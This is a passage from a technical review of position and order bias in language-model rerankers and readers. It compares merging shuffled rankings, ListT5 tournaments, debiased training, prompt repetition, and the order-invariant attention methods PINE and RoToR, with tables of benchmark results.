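The third version used only eight heads and lost 0.6 points on average when the list was reversed. It improved on six of the 15 datasets, and its largest loss was 4.5 points. Choosing heads that ignore distractors therefore seems to reduce the order effect as well as raise the score. The comparison with ResRank is rough because Tran and colleagues used fewer passages, a different search system and more datasets.

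A small change in the average score can hide changes for individual queries. In *Glance* (2026), Metinov and Arziev had a model read 20 passages together and then answer a short question about the relevance of each. Across five orders of the same passages, the score on 100 queries varied only between 67.8 and 69.3. But in 9% of cases, a different passage ranked first when the passages were given in a random order instead of the keyword search's order. Those cases matter more than the average if a system passes only the top result to the next step.

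### Merging the rankings of shuffled lists

Raphael Tang and colleagues proposed permutation self-consistency in *Found in the Middle* (2023), a different paper from the 2024 one of the same name mentioned earlier. The model ranks the same list several times, with the list shuffled each time, and software merges the rankings. This extends the comparison of two passages in both orders to lists with too many possible orders to try.

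The merged ranking is the one with the smallest total distance to the model's rankings, where the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they put in opposite order. Suppose three runs return B > C > A, B > A > C and C > B > A. The ranking B > C > A matches the first run and disagrees with each of the other two on one pair, so its total distance is two. Every other ranking has a higher total, so the method returns B > C > A.

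With a sliding window, the method shuffles and merges the passages inside each window. Using 20 shuffles, a pass over 100 passages takes 9 × 20 = 180 calls. The calls for one window can run in parallel, but the nine windows still have to wait for each other. These are the results for GPT-4 on DL19 and a similar set, DL20, where SPLADE++ is a more accurate search system than keyword search:

| First search | Passages | Calls with merging | DL19, without and with merging | DL20, without and with merging |
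|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 100 | 180 | 75.0 → 75.7 | 70.4 → 71.0 |
| Keyword | 20 | 20 | 60.9 → 64.9 | 57.8 → 62.5 |
| SPLADE++ | 100 | 180 | 74.6 → 76.0 | 70.8 → 75.1 |
| SPLADE++ | 20 | 20 | 73.2 → 76.9 | 72.0 → 78.5 |

Merging raised GPT-4's score every time. Reading 100 passages instead of 20 took 160 more calls, and whether it helped depended on the search system. With keyword search, reading 100 worked much better, probably because many relevant passages ranked below 20th. With SPLADE++, the 20-passage version scored higher on both sets with a ninth of the calls. For a developer with a good search system, trying more orders of a short list therefore looks like a better use of computation than reading further down.

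Fewer shuffles may be enough, since merging five rankings gave on average 67% of the improvement from merging twenty and would reduce the number of sliding-window calls to 45. RankVicuna gained little from merging, and its scores fell by about half a point on both sets when SPLADE++ supplied the passages. Raphael Tang and colleagues suggest that RankVicuna's training had already made it robust to order.

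They also proved that the merged ranking approaches the true one as the number of shuffles grows, if each run gets at least some pairs right and the remaining errors are random. If the model misjudges a passage in every order, that assumption fails and merging keeps the mistake. With a limited number of shuffles, a new set of random orders can produce a slightly different ranking. Even with merging, each window still carries only ten passages forward.

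### Encoding the passages separately

Averaging over every order would remove the order effect, but it takes 120 calls for each group of five passages. Yoon and colleagues designed ListT5 to avoid these repeated calls. It uses T5, whose encoder reads the input before a separate decoder writes the output. The encoder processes each passage separately, along with the query and a number from 1 to 5, so every passage starts at the same position and its encoding doesn't depend on the other passages. The decoder receives the five encoded passages and writes their numbers in order of relevance.

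The decoder writes this ranking backwards, from the least relevant passage to the most relevant. Yoon and colleagues compare this to crossing out wrong options in a multiple-choice question. This order averaged 50.9 on BEIR, compared with 49.4 for a version that started with the most relevant passage.

The test for position bias used over 800 lists built from a set of financial questions. Each list had one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones, and the relevant passage was moved through all five positions. The flip rate below is the share of lists for which the model's top choice changed at least once.

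| Model | Accuracy at positions 1 to 5 | Position gap (points) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 88.3%, 68.1%, 78.7%, 65.9%, 75.8% | 22.4 | 37.9% |
| GPT-4 | 94.6%, 90.5%, 84.4%, 86.8%, 84.8% | 10.2 | 17.2% |
| ListT5 | 85.3%, 85.6%, 82.2%, 83.3%, 82.6% | 3.4 | 9.6% |

ListT5 had the least order effect, but GPT-4 was more accurate at every position, by 2.2 to 9.3 points. ListT5's remaining flips probably come from the number labels, which change whenever a passage moves. On a smaller set of medical questions, ListT5's position gap was 12.3 points, about half of GPT-4's 24.5.

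Because ListT5 reads only five passages at a time, a sliding window would be inefficient. A window of five can carry at most four passages forward, so finding the ten best of 100 takes several passes and between 162 and 280 calls, depending on the step size. ListT5 instead runs a tournament. The 100 passages form 20 groups of five, the 20 winners form four groups, and the four winners meet in a final, which makes 25 calls in total. To find the second-best passage, ListT5 removes the winner and reruns only the three groups it was in. Finding the ten best therefore takes 25 + 9 × 3 = 52 calls. A version in which two passages advance from each group takes 67 calls and scored 0.3 points higher on BEIR, perhaps because a relevant passage can still advance after one mistake.

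The tournament also prevents trapping, since any passage can reach the final from any starting rank. The starting order still affects which passages are compared, and shuffling it lowered the average score over five datasets by 0.4 points, compared with 1.2 points for the same model with a sliding window. For models that can read 20 passages at once, Yoon and colleagues calculated that the tournament would take nine calls, the same as one sliding-window pass. GPT-3.5's scores were similar with either method on most datasets.

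### Correcting the bias in training

Qiao and colleagues changed how a reranker is trained instead of how it reads the passages. Their model, DebiasFirst, has 7 billion parameters and uses the usual window of 20 passages, so a pass over 100 passages still takes nine calls. They argue that rerankers favour early passages partly because of the architecture and partly because the relevant passages in the training data usually come early.

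The method has two parts. The first rearranges the training lists by shuffling the passages, dividing them into groups and rotating the groups, so that relevant passages appear throughout the list. The second reweights the training examples. Using 30,000 shuffled lists, the researchers counted how often an existing reranker moved a passage from each input position *i* to each output position *j*. They call this frequency the propensity, ω(*i*, *j*). In training, the weight of a pair of passages is divided by the product of their propensities:

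weight ∝ 1 ÷ (ω(*i₁*, *j₁*) × ω(*i₂*, *j₂*)).

If one move is twice as common as another, pairs that include it count half as much, other things being equal. The model therefore learns more from moves that the bias makes rare, such as moving a passage from the end of the list to the top.

The table shows average scores over ten datasets when the passages came in the search system's order and when the researchers shuffled them:

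| Training | Search order | Shuffled | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rearranged lists | 50.2 | 40.3 | 9.9 |
| Randomly shuffled lists | 51.6 | 49.8 | 1.8 |
| Shuffled and rotated lists | 51.9 | 51.9 | 0.0 |
| Shuffled and rotated lists, with reweighting (DebiasFirst) | 52.4 | 52.0 | 0.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from ordinary shuffling, which cuts the loss from 9.9 points to 1.8. Rotation removes nearly all of the rest. Reweighting adds half a point to these averages when the passages are in search order and almost nothing after a shuffle. But in a separate test, it also made the scores more even across positions.

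That test moved one relevant passage through all 20 positions. DebiasFirst's score stayed nearly constant, while the other rerankers did worse when the passage came late. But DebiasFirst scored lower than one competitor when the passage was in the first three positions, and lower than two others when it was in the first four. A developer whose search system nearly always puts the relevant passage near the top might therefore prefer a more biased model.

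Training took about seven hours on four A100 processors, plus the reranking needed to estimate the propensities. After that, the correction requires no extra calls, so it uses much less compute than merging for a service that handles many queries. Qiao and colleagues also compared it with permutation self-consistency, using 20 shuffled orders. On DL19, DebiasFirst scored higher with any single order than a similar uncorrected reranker did after merging all 20. On DL20, it did so for 17 of the 20 orders. Merging still improved DebiasFirst a little, so some order effect remained.

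This approach requires access to the model's weights, and Qiao and colleagues tested it only with windows of 20 passages. It makes the model less likely to overlook a relevant passage at the end of a window, but a single pass still carries at most ten passages from each window to the next.

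## Repeating the prompt, and removing order from attention

Retraining a model against position bias takes hours of computation and access to its weights. Developers can also address the bias from causal attention without any training. They can repeat the prompt, so that the model can use the later text when it processes the second copy of the early text, or change the attention step so that document order doesn't affect the calculation.

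### Why a second copy helps

In the earlier example of causal attention, the network processed a story about "the new director" before it reached the director's name. If the prompt repeats all the items, the network processes the story again after the name, within the same model call. Every token in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. The first copy's representations don't change, but the model can use both copies when it writes the answer.

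When the question comes last, repeating the prompt also lets the documents attend to it. In the order documents, question, documents, question, the second copy of each document follows the question. A gain from repetition can therefore come from linking documents to the question or to each other, and only the links between documents concern document order. *Lost in the Middle* suggests that access to the question isn't enough to remove position bias, since placing the question both before and after the documents barely changed how accuracy varied with position.

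Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested the method on seven models of early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. They used five public benchmarks and two list tasks of their own. They ran the three multiple-choice benchmarks both with the question first and with the options first, for a total of ten tests per model and 70 overall. They counted a difference as a win or a loss if its p-value was below 0.1. Without reasoning, repetition won 47 tests and lost none. Chance alone would give about three or four of each.

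The gains were larger when the options came before the question, so that the first copy of the options had no question before it. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length did not help, so the gains come from the repeated text, not the extra length.

The largest gains came on the two list tasks. In one, the model had to return the 25th of 50 names, and repeating the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.33% to 97.33%. In the other, the model had to find the name between two given names in a list of 40 with many repeats. A third copy of the prompt often improved accuracy on both tasks substantially further. These tasks are built to show the method at its best, and few users need to find a name by its position in a list.

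### Reasoning as a second reading

When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, repeating the prompt improved performance in five tests, reduced it in one and made no significant difference in 22. They point out that reasoning often starts by restating the prompt, which already gives the model a second copy of the important parts.

*Echoes as Anchors* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this habit in three open reasoning models, which began 71% to 86% of their answers to school mathematics problems by restating the question. One model was right more often when it restated the question than when it did not (63.8% against 57.2%), but the two groups of questions may have differed in difficulty. The stronger evidence is that inserting a restatement into failed answers raised accuracy by 7.9 to 10.4 points in two reasoning models, but had no such effect in a base model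 without reasoning training. Restating the relevant text may also partly explain why thinking models had such small position gaps in the tests by Li and colleagues.

In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated both the image and the question. This raised the average score over 12 benchmarks for all 12 models they tested, including GPT-5.4 mini (by 1.7 points), Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3) and Gemini 3 Flash (1.1). The gains were similar with and without reasoning, unlike the gains from repeating text, which shrank when the model reasoned. Written reasoning can restate a sentence, but it can't process the image again with the question in context. In some models, even a blank image between two copies of the question improved reasoning, which suggests that the network used the extra positions to store intermediate results.

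### Recurrent models

*Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) proposed the idea earlier for recurrent language models such as Mamba, which carry a fixed-size memory from token to token instead of a KV cache that grows with the text. Such a model has to select what to store as it reads, so it would need to store every fact in a document if the question came afterwards, but only the relevant one if the question came first.

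They made this precise with a task in which the model reads two sets of numbers and reports which numbers they have in common. If set A is 7, 11, 17, 16, 4, 6, 9 and set B is 8, 1, 5, 6, the model has to remember seven numbers when it reads A first but only four when it reads B first, so the smaller set should come first. In small recurrent networks trained on this task, accuracy was higher when the smaller set came first, and the difference tended to be largest in the networks with the least memory.

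Repeating the prompt removes the need to choose which set comes first. The text A, B, A, B contains B followed by A, so a model can store B on the first reading and check A against it on the second. Arora and colleagues proved that, with repetition, one type of recurrent network can solve the task using memory proportional to the smaller set, whichever set came first. They also proved that networks built only from a certain kind of convolution do not get this saving.

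In practice, repeating the document and the question raised accuracy by an average of 11.0 points over 16 small models and six tasks. In the published scores, the two transformers gained 8.6 and 10.0 points, and the 14 recurrent models gained 11.3 on average. The transformers kept every token in their KV cache, so a shortage of memory can't explain their gain, and it may explain less of the recurrent models' gain than the theory suggests.

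### The order effect after repetition

Higher accuracy doesn't show that a model has become less sensitive to order, because the second copy has an order too. Leviathan and colleagues measured accuracy, output length and delay, and the only orders they compared were question first and options first. Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing Multi-Hop Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing the order effect itself. (They are a different group from the developers of Tree of Agents.)

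They first measured the effect without repetition, on questions that need two, three or four documents. They gave four small models only the necessary documents, in every possible order. For each question, they chose the orders that made the right answer most and least probable. Scores for these best and worst orders differed by 10 to 26 points. Any fixed ordering rule would produce a smaller position gap, because the best and worst orders can differ from question to question.

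They then added irrelevant documents to make five per question, and repeated the documents in each of the 120 orders. The worst orders improved the most in all four models, while orders near the best got slightly worse in Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. The range narrowed, though some of this could come from how the orders were chosen. If repetition merely changed which order works best for a question, the old worst order would also tend to improve and the old best one to get worse.

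A second test avoids this problem. Yu and colleagues moved the necessary documents through the list as a block, as in *Lost in the Middle*. With one copy, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini did worse when the block was in the middle. With two copies, the block's position hardly affected their scores. This is good evidence that repetition shrinks the position gap in small models. Neither test gives a flip rate, so individual answers may still change with the order.

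The prompts in these experiments began with the question, so the model could already use it when reading the first copy of each document. The gains from repetition must therefore come from something else, most likely the links between documents. GPT-4o-mini gained an average of 4.6 points over nine types of question when it answered directly, but only 0.6 when it reasoned first. Llama-3.1-8B still gained 6.0 points with reasoning, mostly from one type of question, compared with 8.4 without reasoning.

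### Repeating in reverse

Yu and colleagues proved that *k* copies of a list contain the *k* necessary documents in every order. To find a given order, take its first document from the first copy, its second from the second copy, and so on. Two copies of 1, 2, 3 give the text 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, which contains every order except 3, 2, 1. If the second copy runs backwards, the text is 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1, which contains 3, 2, 1 but not 2, 1, 3 or 3, 1, 2. These counts, five of six orders and four of six, match the earlier calculation for memory agents that read a document twice with the same notes.

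On this argument, a second copy in the same order should be at least as good as a reversed one. The researchers tested both with Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 questions of each type. Compositional and inference questions link two facts, comparison questions compare two things directly, and bridge-comparison questions need four documents, like the earlier one about the directors of two films. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the averages give each type equal weight:

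| Second copy | Compositional | Comparison | Inference | Bridge-comparison | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.10 | 55.77 | 40.75 | 34.86 | 42.37 |
| Same order | 48.15 | 58.13 | 44.81 | 65.11 | 54.05 |
| Reversed | 50.65 | 63.35 | 42.90 | 67.11 | 56.00 |
| Shuffled | 51.25 | 63.40 | 43.33 | 65.97 | 55.99 |

Reversing the second copy gained two points on average over repeating it unchanged, but so did shuffling it, so the backward direction had no special value. More than half of the gain came from comparison questions, where paraphrasing or summarising the second copy also helped. Which turn of the conversation held the second copy mattered more than its order. These tests put it in the model's turn, and moving it to the user's message, in the same order, raised the average to 59.79.

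In the main experiments, a third copy usually helped further. But on an artificial list task with up to ten extra copies, some models began to lose accuracy, particularly Qwen2.5-7B. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the repeated irrelevant text, since the loss disappeared when they removed that text. Too much repetition can also lower the probability of a single word. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) repeated one word up to 30 times and measured its probability in a new sentence. For the typical word, the probability eventually fell below its peak in all 13 models. In Qwen2.5-14B, it fell from 22.3% after three copies to 6.5% after 30. This is much more extreme repetition than adding one extra copy of a varied prompt.

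### The cost of a second copy

A repeated prompt has twice as many tokens and fills twice as much KV cache. Attention work grows with the square of the length, so two copies need four times as many comparisons between tokens. For the earlier prompt of 1,120 tokens:

| Method | Tokens processed | Tokens in the cache of each call | Attention comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1,120 | 1,120 | 0.6 million |
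| Forward and backward in separate calls | 2,240 | 1,120 | 1.3 million |
| Two copies in one call | 2,240 | 2,240 | 2.5 million |

The rest of the network's work only doubles, so the total rises by a factor between two and four, close to two for short prompts. The delay may not rise, because prefill processes the tokens in parallel. Leviathan and colleagues found longer delays only with Anthropic's models on very long requests.

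When a prompt has the order documents, question, documents, question, a service can reuse stored results only for the first copy of the documents. It has to process the second copy again for each new question, because that copy comes after the question.

Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PARTREP*, reduced the overhead by repeating only part of the prompt. Their method pauses prefill partway through the model's layers, and a small added network estimates which tokens the model would be least able to predict from the preceding text. The method appends the top 15% of these to the prompt, after an instruction to pay attention to them, and then finishes prefill. The reasoning is that repeating surprising words helps more than repeating predictable ones, which add little, because surprising words may carry information that appears nowhere else.

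These are the averages over seven benchmarks with Qwen2.5-3B:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens in the KV cache | Prefill computation (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repetition | 66.9% | 236 | 1.55 |
| Full repetition | 68.5% | 471 | 3.14 |
| PartRep | 68.3% | 280 | 2.48 |
| Full repetition, then deleting the first copy | 64.4% | 236 | 3.15 |

PartRep kept 1.4 of the 1.6 points gained by full repetition, while using 59.4% of full repetition's cache and 79.0% of its prefill computation. It needs about 19% more cache and 60% more computation than a single copy. The last row shows the result of keeping only the second copy in the cache, a saving that Leviathan and colleagues had suggested. In this model, doing so lowered the score below that of a single copy.

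The results also qualify the record of 47 wins and no losses. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, full repetition lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 62.5% to 60.3% and that of Gemma 4 E4B from 74.0% to 72.9%, while PartRep raised both. On a long-context test with Qwen2.5-3B, full repetition gained 1.5 points at 4,000 tokens and 2.3 at 8,000, but nothing at 16,000.

PartRep needs a small network trained for each model, so it can't run on a model that developers reach only through a provider's interface. Widjaja and colleagues measured accuracy, not order effects. The appended words keep their original order, and a list of separate words may preserve little of the connection between two documents. An optional setting partly addresses this by adding the neighbouring words.

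### PINE: two-way attention between documents

Wang and colleagues proposed PINE in their study of the causes of position bias. It removes order from attention by changing both the causal mask and the positions, and it needs no training.

Suppose a prompt contains documents A, B and C, followed by a question. PINE first lets the documents attend to each other in both directions, so A can attend to B and C. Within each document, a word can still attend only to earlier words.

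The documents then need positions that don't depend on their order in the prompt. Training has taught the model to attend only to text that comes before the current token. PINE therefore treats each document as the last one while computing that document's own representations. It sorts the others by importance, with the most important one nearest. The importance of B to A is

importance(A, B) = Σ softmax(*qᵢ* · *kⱼ* / √*d*) ÷ (number of tokens in B),

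where the sum covers every token *i* in A and every token *j* in B. The vectors *q* and *k* are those that attention compares, *d* is their length, and PINE leaves out the position encodings at this stage. Dividing by the length of B stops long documents from ranking high just because they are long. If B is more important to A than C is, the order for A is C, B, A. The order for B might be A, C, B. Each token of the question and of the answer also sorts all three documents by its own scores.

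The proof that order can't matter goes layer by layer. The first layer receives only the words' initial vectors, which contain no positions. So the importance scores, the positions PINE derives from those scores, and the layer's output are all independent of the order of the documents. The next layer receives that output, so the same argument applies to it. For this to work, PINE has to replace the usual calculation in every layer and every attention head.

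### What PINE gains

Some of PINE's largest gains came in judging which of two answers to a reasoning problem is better. Wang and colleagues compared PINE with the same models reading the answers in shuffled order. The midpoint column below, calculated from their figures, is the average of the two fixed orders:

| Model | Right answer first | Right answer second | Midpoint | Shuffled | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
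| Llama-3-8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

A shuffled test puts the right answer first about half the time, so its score should be near the midpoint of the two fixed-order scores. For several models it is lower than both, which random shuffling can't easily explain. Across the nine models tested, PINE gained an average of 7.1 points over the shuffled scores but only about 3.6 over the midpoints. The second figure is probably the fairer estimate. By that measure, most models still show a useful gain, but Qwen1.5-72B is a clear exception.

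PINE also beat asking the model in both orders and combining the results. On the same reasoning problems, PINE scored 73.4% with Llama-3-8B and 63.0% with Qwen1.5-7B, compared with 69.0% and 58.2% for the two-order method. Across a wider range of judging tasks, the differences were less than a point. PINE took about twice as long as ordinary reading, or about as long as calling the model twice.

The case for PINE is weaker with retrieved documents. In Llama-3-70B, it scored 1.2 points above the average for ordinary reading with one relevant document among ten, but 2.0 points below with one among twenty. It does better than ordinary reading when the relevant document is in the worst positions, and worse when it is in the best ones. It also took about eight times as long with twenty documents, though Wang and colleagues had not optimised the software. A version with two-way attention but the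 original positions scored a further 1.5 points lower with twenty documents. This version avoids the sorting, but no longer guarantees that document order has no effect on the output.

PINE changes the attention calculation, so it works only with models whose weights and software the developer controls, while repeating the prompt doesn't require that access.

### RoToR: one fixed order

In *RoToR*, Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025) found a practical flaw in PINE. Its importance scores are so close together that they often become equal when rounded to the 16-bit numbers common in language models. With 30 documents, only 17.3 of the scores were distinct on average. The order of tied documents can then depend on the original prompt, which breaks the invariance proved for PINE.

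RoToR sorts the documents once, by a rule that ignores their order in the prompt. The simplest rule is roughly alphabetical. RoToR then treats the sorted list as a circle, so that each document again comes last in its own ordering. If the sorted list is A, B, C, D, the order for document B is C, D, A, B, and the order for document C is D, A, B, C. The question and the answer always use A, B, C, D. Every layer and head uses these same positions, which keeps the calculation closer to the one used in training.

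Yoon and colleagues repeated the test with one relevant document among twenty, without numbering the documents. The table shows average accuracy over five positions and the position gap in points:

| Model | Ordinary: average | Gap | PINE: average | Gap | RoToR: average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.7% | 3.8 | 55.7% | 0.7 | 60.0% | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.1% | 1.9 | 65.8% | 0.4 | 67.8% | 0.3 |
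| Qwen1.5-4B | 50.1% | 13.6 | 48.4% | 0.8 | 49.8% | 0.3 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 60.3% | 16.5 | 59.1% | 0.8 | 62.8% | 0.4 |

RoToR was more accurate than PINE in all four models. Its gaps between document orders are small but not zero, even though no two documents tied in the sorting. Rounding errors that depend on the order of the calculations are a likely cause.

With ordinary reading, Qwen1.5-7B was right 72.5% of the time when the relevant document came first, compared with about 63% with RoToR in any position. The averages don't show this difference, but it means the model would be more accurate with ordinary reading if the search system nearly always ranks the right document first.

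RoToR cut PINE's running time by 23% with ten documents and by 43% with thirty, but it still needs much more computation than the original model. With thirty documents, the measured increase was about 15 times the original amount, compared with 22 times for PINE.

### Keeping the items apart

A simpler way to remove order is to stop the items from attending to each other and give them all the same starting position. This works badly for documents. In the RoToR experiments, one such method, Set-Based Prompting, scored exactly the same at every position. But its accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B was 42.5% with ten documents, 26.3% with twenty and 14.1% with thirty, while accuracy with ordinary reading stayed above 50% throughout.

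Removing order from attention works much better for short answer options. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, compared eight remedies for order effects in typed decision models. In their tree attention method, the model processes each option using the question but not the other options, so a single call gives the same answer for any order. Tree attention lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points when applied to a model without retraining, but average accuracy did not fall when the model was trained with it.

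Training on reordered options had little effect in that comparison, whereas training on shuffled lists had greatly helped the reranker DebiasFirst. The decision model's training data already had the right answers spread evenly over the positions, so it contained less bias to correct.

Invariance to order is a drawback when the order carries meaning. For example, the option "none of the above" makes sense only after the others. With the options in their original order, RoToR lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU from 68.3% to 63.2%. Yoon and colleagues therefore ran both the ordinary model and RoToR on each question and took the more confident answer, with a bonus for the ordinary model. This raised accuracy to 68.5%, but order affected the combined system almost as much as the ordinary model. Reversing the options lowered its accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 3.5 for the ordinary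 model and 0.6 for RoToR alone.
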